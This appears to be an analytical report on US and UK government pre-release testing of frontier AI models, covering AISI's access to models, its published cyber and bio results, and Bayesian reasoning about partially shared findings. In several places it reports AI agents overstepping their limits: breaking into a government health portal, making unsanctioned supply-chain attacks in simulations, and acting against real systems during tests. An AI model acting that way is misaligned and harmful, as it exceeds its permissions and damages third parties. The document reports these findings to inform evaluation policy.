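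OpenAI came under similar pressure in late June, when the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios reported this in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one unnamed source, and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI did begin with a small group of trusted partners.

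### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic said the same in its announcement.

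On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head reportedly helped to stop CAISI's publications in June. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request very probably happened, because the three sources, though unnamed, include officials of both governments, and the British government had little reason to confirm an embarrassing story if it was false. Neither government has published the text of the request.

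It is less certain that the request explains why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to withhold the model, while Politico wrote more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have complied. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's story, and the date of the request is not public. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and AISI received no explanation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic may have acted on an early form of the request, or, after what happened in June, it may have anticipated what the government wanted.

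It is also unclear which other models the request affected. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro took the request to cover these models, but added "if confirmed", and AISI did not tell ITPro whether it had tested them. Outsiders usually can't find out which models AISI has tested. Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament in January that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested.

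### The return of access in October

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story and a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had reversed its decision, so the actual interruption could have been shorter or longer. For Mythos 5.1, it had already lasted almost six weeks by the time of the Telegraph report.

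Narayan confirmed the change in a speech on 12 October, saying that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The newspapers wrote that access had returned, but "retain" suggests that AISI never lost all of it. Narayan's word may be more accurate, because Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is known to have missed. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying.

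*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that American developers may now give Britain early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration. This allows the companies to share models but does not require it. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper article that also relays the Telegraph's report, names the companies covered as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The two governments have not said publicly whether American agencies still test models first, how long AISI gets with each model, or whether it may pass on what it finds. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

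The best evidence that the new arrangement works came on 1 December, when AISI published a cyber test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which had been on sale for about two weeks. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's statement that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the newer model. This means that AISI had a version the public never received, though it doesn't quite prove that AISI finished its work before the launch. There is no comparable public evidence for Anthropic or Google. AISI plans further tests on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

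### Whether the policy covered every new model

The senior official told Politico that American review before foreign testing "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The table compares this claim with AISI's known access.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access before release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Tested in April | British ministers' open letter |
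| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes | Minister in the Lords; Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | No | De Zoete's letter; Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes | De Zoete's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Unnamed sources on the White House request |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Apparently | OpenAI's statement |

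De Zoete's letter shows that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but not whether it did so before or after the Americans. The test contradicts the official's claim if the official meant that AISI had to wait until a model was on the market. If the official meant only that American agencies go first, the claim could still be true, because they could have finished with Astra before AISI began.

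Fable 5 fits the claim less well. Anthropic named the US government and AISI together among those who had tested its safeguards in the weeks before the launch, which suggests they worked in parallel. If Axios was right that the request about GPT-5.6 was the first of its kind, the White House had not intervened before a launch until late June. The official was probably describing a practice that was a few months old and unevenly applied as if it were a settled rule.

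The administration has also denied that it makes such decisions. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites two people who told CNBC that the government was dictating which organisations received the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes an official's reply that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That reply is hard to reconcile with a policy for every new frontier model, unless the policy consists only of requests that companies can refuse.

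### The case for letting American agencies test first

The official's main reason was that American systems should be secure before the government's partners receive the models. American agencies that get a model first can look for and fix flaws in federal networks while few others have it. Each additional institute that tests the model is also another place where a thief could steal access to it, often to a version with weakened safeguards.

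This concern became easier to understand in September. The day before Politico's story, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own with software tools, had broken into a government health data portal in June. Some people in Britain had also defended the earlier export controls. One peer argued in the Lords that the US government had used the laws it had to act urgently on a security flaw, and that it had cut off American companies too.

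The argument supports a head start for the United States, but the length it supports depends on how American agencies use the time. If they spent a week repairing federal systems, AISI would lose little testing time. If they took the whole 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows and the developer then launched at once, AISI would have no time to test the model before release. The security argument is also much stronger against a wide release than against a test by a small government institute in an allied country. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and when a developer fixes one, its American users are safer too.

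The official gave a second reason, "because they're American companies". This reason is unrelated to patching and would justify excluding AISI even from a model with no cyber skills. National pride and that week's politics may have played a part. Prime Minister Burnham was at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in global AI safety, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

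Chatham House had argued more broadly against such restrictions in July. It said that cutting off allies and foreign institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in one. It also doubted that tight control would stop similar capabilities from spreading. The point about evidence is stronger in AISI's case, because the White House could accept that other developers will catch up within months and still want those months to repair its own systems.

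The British government avoided a public quarrel. In its September statement, it stressed its close work with the United States and the companies, and added that these risks "do not stop at national borders". In his letter, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, De Zoete argued more specifically that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This implies that testing GPT-6 Astra also gives Britain some idea of what Mythos 5.1 can do. That is reasonable for general cyber ability, since leading developers tend to reach similar levels within months of one another. It works badly for safeguards, because a jailbreak that fails on Astra may succeed on Mythos 5.1, and only someone with access to Mythos 5.1 can test that.

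Others in Britain wanted to depend less on American goodwill. The peer who described AISI's findings on Fable 5 called for a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches in Britain. That power would have helped little in June, because Anthropic could not have renewed British testers' access without breaking American law. It might help against a request without legal force, although a developer could respond by keeping the model out of Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI take on work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British firms that evaluate AI and studying how to verify what AI agents do.

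The developers had reasons to satisfy both sides. The request left them to choose between refusing AISI and displeasing the White House, according to *ΗΠΑ*, a report on the Greek news site enikos.gr that relays Politico's story. After June they also knew that the government could turn a request into an order within hours. Anthropic had objected to that order, arguing that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It made no public objection in September. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it promised to coordinate with the US government on expanding access to "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). OpenAI had given AISI its flagship before release and declined to comment on the request.

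### What European law obtained

AISI tested Mythos in April, although it had no power to demand access. The EU AI Office has that power, but in June the EU received only an offer of access, which it lost within days. Chatham House attributes the offer to negotiation rather than a legal demand. The office had little leverage because Anthropic was supplying Mythos only to selected partners and had arguably not placed it on the European market, and because the Commission could not yet impose fines.

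Once the June order was in force, Anthropic could not have met even a valid European demand for Mythos 5 without breaking American export law. Chatham House presumed in early July that the EU would regain access. That may have been too optimistic, since only American organisations had regained Mythos 5 by then, and two months later nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. According to newspaper reports, the October reversal applied only to Britain.

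The AI Office may have a better argument based on Fable 5, which Anthropic has offered worldwide since July. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, the office could claim that this model is on the European market and demand a version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic could reply that Mythos 5 is a separate product. It is unclear whether the office has tried this. If it succeeded, it would get evidence that testing the public version could not provide to any European body, but only after Fable 5 had gone on sale.

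## What has been published and what is missing

Outsiders cannot count the institutes' secret results, but they can compare how much the institutes publish about each danger and about each country's models. If what the institutes withhold depends on danger and politics, we would expect them to publish numbers for cyber results, summaries for chemical and biological ones, and almost nothing on nuclear ones. We would also expect them to report more freely on models from rival states than on American ones, and the Network's joint tests to avoid the most sensitive subjects.

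### Cyber attack

AISI publishes more about cyberattacks than about any other danger. In its simpler tests, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a short piece of hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks in April 2026. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

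Capture the flag tests one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

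Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six doesn't prove much. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three times or fewer in about one in six batches of ten. Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, gives better evidence of progress, because the April version never completed it and the newer one did so in three of ten attempts.

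AISI explained that The Last Ones is easier than a real target because it has no active defenders or defensive tools and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

On 1 December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted for the attacker to find. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays an account that the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to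 the goal.

The simulated company has three separately administered Windows networks, for office work, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on individual computers, and a dedicated machine for administrators. The model starts on a computer connected to the network but has no login details. The testers tell it to recover the hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research network's main administrator account, and give it no further guidance.

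| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than three in ten, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time.

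Help Net Security lists the many caveats AISI attached. The testers had disabled OpenAI's cyber safeguards. No security team, human or automated, responded to the attack. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

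The most important caveat is that an error in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting through the outer defences. The next version of the range will test one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

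AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for an attacker who already has a foothold, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It is less convincing for an attack from outside, because the models skipped part of that attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's Peter Haigh also cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

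An ally could make good use of this publication, which reports the success rate, the price of an attack, the missing defences and the testers' own error. A foreign cyber agency, for example, could revise its advice to hospitals without seeing a transcript.

### Biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives many numerical results in biology and chemistry, not just summaries. It draws on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. AISI wrote two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each. Human experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. The best models scored about 60% higher than the biologists, which works out to roughly 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the biologists scored 44% and the best models almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%.

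AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, and marked them out of ten. A protocol that scored below five lacked something essential. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. Models were weaker at designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. The best models retrieved the right sequences every time when given the database keys, but models struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. For example, they failed to join the pieces in the right order.

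In one uplift study, non-experts wrote a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Neither group's success rate can be calculated from this ratio alone, but if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate for the other group would be about 54%. AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and said it hoped to publish more of these results.

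AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". It identified three tests of advice based on laboratory photographs only by letter (Task A, B and C) and field. It reported that experts scored 48% on the virology task and that models surpassed the experts on two of the three tasks in 2025, but not which procedure the photographs showed. AISI also pooled its results to show trends rather than to compare particular models or developers.

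The report treats cyber results in the same way, but UK AISI published more of them afterwards. Between January and mid-November 2026, it published at least seven posts that measured models' cyber abilities, several of them about one named model. It published two posts under the heading of chemistry and biology, both on 26 October. One found that removing hazardous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, though further training might undo it. The other tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Neither measured how far a named chatbot could help a novice make a weapon.

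Another government can therefore look up how well GPT-6.2 Astra attacks a simulated network, but for biology AISI has published a trend from December 2025 without model names. AISI may publish more detail about cyber because it judges that many businesses can act on a cyber warning, while few people outside government can act on a warning about a virus. Fear of showing attackers which model to choose can't fully explain the difference, because it applies to cyber attacks too.

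Nuclear weapons fit the expectation best. The chapter on dangerous capabilities in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* has sections on chemistry and biology and on cyber attack, but none on nuclear weapons. AISI's posts up to mid-November include no nuclear evaluation either. The public figures come from developers, such as OpenAI's 70% on unclassified questions and Anthropic's results for its classifier, and neither shows how much a model would help a weapons designer. AISI may do little nuclear testing, rather than keep its results secret, because nuclear weapons were not among the risks that Kyle emphasised when he redirected it in 2025.

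### Chinese and American models

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it, so defenders had a little time to prepare.

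The institutes used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run their own code on the target, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

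On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 11, and the leading American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not how easily the public could misuse them.

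UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. They could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They reported no chemical or biological results. In the text, they name both open-weight models but refer to the others only as groups, such as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

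CAISI had already published evaluations of two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but lagged behind the leading American models. The tests covered cyber attack, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. The Kimi K3 assessment is also the known exception to the halt in CAISI's public reports. CAISI's record therefore fits the expectation well that institutes report more freely on rival states' models.

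There are exceptions from before CAISI got its present mandate. According to UK AISI, the British and American governments' AI institutes published reports in November and December 2024 on their joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

UK AISI has published evaluations of Mythos Preview, the Astra models and GPT-5.5. It concluded from the GPT-5.5 evaluation that recent gains in cyber ability were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some of AISI's findings were unwelcome to the developers. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that the victim obtains from someone else. In October AISI examined why Anthropic's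 Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during AISI's testing.

AISI discloses less about ways around safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, but calls them only Model A and Model B. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. This showed the public that some safeguards had improved a great deal, without revealing which company's they were. By contrast, the institutes named Kimi K3 when they reported that its safeguards had failed to stop it.

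Politics may explain these differences, but so may access. Anyone can download the Chinese models in these reports, or soon could, so an institute needs no agreement with the developer to test them. The strongest American models are closed, and an institute that wants early access to the next one has a reason to respect the company's wishes. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how institutes report on Chinese and American open-weight models, but too few evaluations of American open-weight models are public to settle the matter.

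### The Network's joint tests

The Network's pilot in November 2024 tested an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but only on harmless tasks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose school-level mathematics problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and general-knowledge questions in fourteen languages. The members knew that models already did very well on at least the first two, but their aim was to learn how to test together rather than to discover anything new about Llama.

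The institutes of Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model on the mathematics problems with a similar method, but their first results differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different ways of extracting its final answers. After they corrected for these, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

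On the reading test, the gap came from elicitation. The American testers let the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, and it scored 82.7. Singapore's testers gave basic instructions with a few examples and got 77.5, while the British gave basic instructions alone and got 73.3. In a secret test of a dangerous model, a gap of nine points could put two allies on different sides of a threshold. They would find it much harder to trace the cause, because the transcripts and prompts used to trace it in the pilot are among the material governments most want to protect.

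The Network had moved closer to real dangers by its third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia contributed testers from its national science agency, a university and two private organisations. Singapore and Britain published the findings.

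The cybersecurity strand did cover a sensitive subject, though its aim was still to improve methods and agree on common practices. Neither exercise included biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The Network's mixed membership is probably the reason, because a joint test would require every participant to hold the weapons questions. Governments have done more sensitive testing in pairs, as Britain and the United States did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3.

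### Why a result may be missing

Unpublished results aren't necessarily alarming. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used outside data to estimate that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. In July 2026, it disclosed that its internal tests during 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. Those tests specifically covered cyber attack, so the two estimates don't conflict. But AISI evidently held its measurement for some time before publishing it, even though the result was, if anything, reassuring.

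Some findings are missing because the test never took place. AISI has no pre-release findings of its own on Mythos 5.1 to withhold, because Anthropic launched the model without giving AISI access. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident, which it reported in August, in which agents with internet access acted against real systems and people. By 1 October it was able to resume most evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was part of the reason for the lack of new cyber results in September, which an outsider might have mistaken for secrecy. AISI later ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the results don't show what the Astra models could have done with online help.

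Partial publication can be just as ambiguous. In December 2025 AISI published success rates for the first three of nine stages in one of its cyber ranges. It may have withheld the other six rates because they were sensitive. But models rarely completed the second and third stages at the time, so there may have been few successes to report in the later ones.

Gaps in published American results are the hardest to interpret, because the tests themselves may be secret. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced its framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but did not release it. Without the framework, an ally can't work out which results ought to exist, so it can't tell whether the Americans tested whether a model could help with a virus and classified the answer, withheld the answer because they had promised the developer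 confidentiality, or never ran the test.

In its post on Zero Energy, AISI inferred that the models could probably do more than this test had measured, because they had devised and tested their own hypotheses and built tools in ways it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's belief that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared", which readers could easily take to mean that AISI had found something worse and kept it secret. Engadget quotes a longer version, which ends "in this blog" and gives the models' novel behaviour as the reason for this belief.

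AISI had good grounds for that inference. In 2025 it spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The Astra models might improve in the same way. AISI may also hold unpublished results about them, but its remark is not evidence of this.

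## What partial sharing does to a joint assessment

Two governments can each hold an accurate test result and still miss a danger that the two results together would reveal. They can also raise a false alarm by counting the same result twice.

### Two results and one threshold

Two institutes, North and South, are worried about a new model. Before testing it, both think there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that it would materially help an attacker. Their governments have agreed to start emergency measures, such as pressing the developer to withdraw the model, once the chance reaches 50%. That threshold suits governments that think a needless emergency is about as bad as a missed one.

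North runs a classified test, and the model does well. North believes that a dangerous model would do this well 60% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time, so the result is six times as likely if the model is dangerous. This figure is the likelihood ratio, which the CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* describes as the weight of the evidence that changes the odds. North multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the revised odds. Odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, which is six chances in fifteen, or 40%.

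South's test is weaker. A dangerous model would do well on it 60% of the time and a harmless one 20%, so a good score is only three times as likely if the model is dangerous. South's odds that the model is dangerous become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

| Evidence counted | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| South's result | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
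| North's result | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Both, if independent | 18 | 18 to 9 | 67% |

Neither government would act on its own result, but the two results together give them good reason to act. They may multiply the two ratios only if the results are independent, meaning that one would not help predict the other if you already knew whether the model was dangerous. Officials who saw only the two percentages might average them, get about 33%, and do nothing. But each result raised the chance above 10%, so together they should raise it further than either did alone.

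Both tests would give an alarming result for 36% of dangerous models (60% of 60%) and 2% of harmless ones. Institutes that pooled their results would catch those dangerous models but also raise false alarms about those harmless ones. Institutes that kept their results to themselves would catch no dangerous models, because neither test alone can raise an institute's estimated probability of danger to 50%.

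Real institutes can't measure these ratios this precisely, because nobody has a hundred models known to be dangerous to try a test on. Officials would have to estimate the ratios, and their estimates might differ.

### When one result is counted twice

Now suppose South never ran a test. An official in North's government mentioned the classified result to a colleague abroad, who passed it on without saying where it came from. The result reached South as a vague report that the model had done well in testing, and South's analysts decided that such a report was three times as likely if the threat was real as if it was not.

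The right answer is now 40%, because everything in South's report was already in North's result. If the two governments multiply both ratios, they get 67% and start emergency measures that the evidence doesn't justify. Counting even the weaker result twice is enough to trigger them, because its ratio of three becomes nine, which brings the odds to 9 to 9, or a 50% chance.

Results often overlap only in part. The institutes may have written their own questions but consulted the same virologist, or tested the same faulty copy of the model. South then has to estimate how many times likelier its result is if the threat is real than if it is not, given North's result. If the answer is 1.5 instead of three, the combined chance that the threat is real is exactly 50%. If it is lower, the governments should not start the measures.

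Officials need to know who wrote the questions, which experts marked the answers and where the model came from to estimate the overlap. An institute preparing a finding for release abroad is likely to remove some of these details because they point to its methods and sources. Under originator control, South's informant should have asked North's permission before passing the result on, which gives North a chance to notice the overlap. But if North agrees on condition that nobody mentions its name, the next reader will be unable to tell that both reports rest on the same result.

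### What silence tells an outsider

A third government, East, has no results of its own but knows that North tests every important model. Suppose North's test is always right about whether a model is dangerous, and North publishes 80% of its harmless results but only 20% of its serious ones. A new model comes out and North publishes nothing.

East can work out what North's silence means by imagining a hundred models. Ten are dangerous, and North says nothing about eight of them. Ninety are harmless, and North says nothing about 18 of them. Eight of the 26 models North is silent about are dangerous, so North's silence raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 31%. North is four times as likely to be silent about a dangerous model as about a harmless one.

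If North banned all publication, it would say nothing about any of the hundred models. Ten of them would still be dangerous, so East should keep its estimate of the chance that a given model is dangerous at 10%.

East may also be unsure whether North ran the test. If North tests only half of all models, it will publish nothing about nine dangerous ones (five untested and four withheld) and 54 harmless ones, so a model it publishes nothing about has about a 14% chance of being dangerous. An institute may have nothing to publish because it has stopped running some of its tests, as AISI did when it paused cyber testing in 2026.

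The same silence can therefore mean 31%, 14% or 10%, depending on a publication policy that East may not know. The halt to CAISI's public assessments in June 2026 was close to a total ban, so an ally who knew about it should have inferred very little from the lack of reports. But that ally would have learned of the halt from a newspaper citing unnamed officials, and the July paper on Kimi K3 showed that exceptions were possible. If officials made exceptions mainly for reassuring results, silence would become informative again.

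A wrong guess about North's publication policy can cause a false alarm. Suppose South's own result puts its estimate at 25%, and South believes that North publishes selectively. South multiplies its ratio of three by four to account for North's silence, reaches 57% and starts emergency measures. If North had stopped publishing any results, South should have stayed at 25%. North could have prevented the mistake by announcing its publication ban, without revealing any result.

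### Exchanging conclusions without the evidence

Suppose North may tell South its conclusion but not its result. North says "40%", which is odds of 6 to 9. South knows that North started from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so it can infer that North's evidence had a likelihood ratio of six. South multiplies this by its own ratio of three, which raises the starting odds to 18 to 9, or 67%. North does the same when it hears South's "25%", so the two institutes pool their evidence without disclosing any test questions.

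In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must reach the same conclusion if they start from the same probabilities, reason correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Suppose North and South have talked for hours and still openly hold to 40% and 25%. Some set of situations remains possible given what both have said. If North would say 40% in all of them, the average chance across them is 40%, and if South would say 25% in all of them, the average is 25%. The same set can't have two averages, so at least one institute must still have something to learn from the other's figure.

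Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how people reach agreement. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that they can do so by taking turns to state their probabilities and revising them each time, provided that each has only finitely many possible pieces of information. But for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both sides repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round and then agree.

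Early agreement can be just as misleading. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) describes two people who each say 25% twice and then both say 75%, without receiving any outside evidence. When the second speaker says 25%, the first learns that the second has not seen anything conclusive, and each repetition rules out more possibilities in the same way. Two governments that give the same figure early in a call may therefore still have more to learn from each other.

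The institutes can also reach a final agreement that differs from the answer their pooled evidence would support. Suppose a developer has built ten models, and everyone knows that exactly one is dangerous. North has tested all ten under code numbers and found that number seven is the dangerous one, but doesn't know which model the developer will release. South knows that the developer will release number seven but has no test results. Both put the chance that the released model will be dangerous at 10%. They agree at once, and repeating the figure to each other would never change it, although their combined evidence makes it certain that the developer will release the dangerous model.

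Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare. Under their assumptions, parties who state their conclusions reach the pooled answer in one step with probability 1. Roughly, different evidence nearly always produces a slightly different probability, so a precise figure reveals the evidence. This is encouraging for allies who can't share secrets, but it depends on precise figures, which governments seldom state.

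The CIA's Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, observed that intelligence analysts typically hedge their conclusions with phrases such as "very likely" and "possibly". South can't recover a ratio of six from "possibly". A yes-or-no answer is worse, because if North says only that the model is below the emergency threshold, South learns nothing. North would have said the same if the model had done badly and the chance had fallen to about 5%. South gives the same answer, and the two governments agree not to act, although their combined evidence puts the chance at 67%.

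Precise figures can also mislead if the partners have different starting points. If South wrongly believes that North began at 25%, it will infer from North's 40% that North's evidence is weak, with a ratio of only two. It will then put the combined chance at 40% and do nothing. South also can't tell from the figure whether North's evidence is the same as its own. To use an ally's conclusion safely, a government needs to know the ally's starting point and roughly where the evidence came from.

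### The Iraqi source "Curveball"

American intelligence agencies made several of these mistakes before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer, whom they later codenamed Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an inquiry that the US president ordered, doesn't name the service, but the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies it as Germany's.

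The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency's officers did not try to check whether he was telling the truth. One official told the WMD Commission that they saw themselves as just a "conduit".

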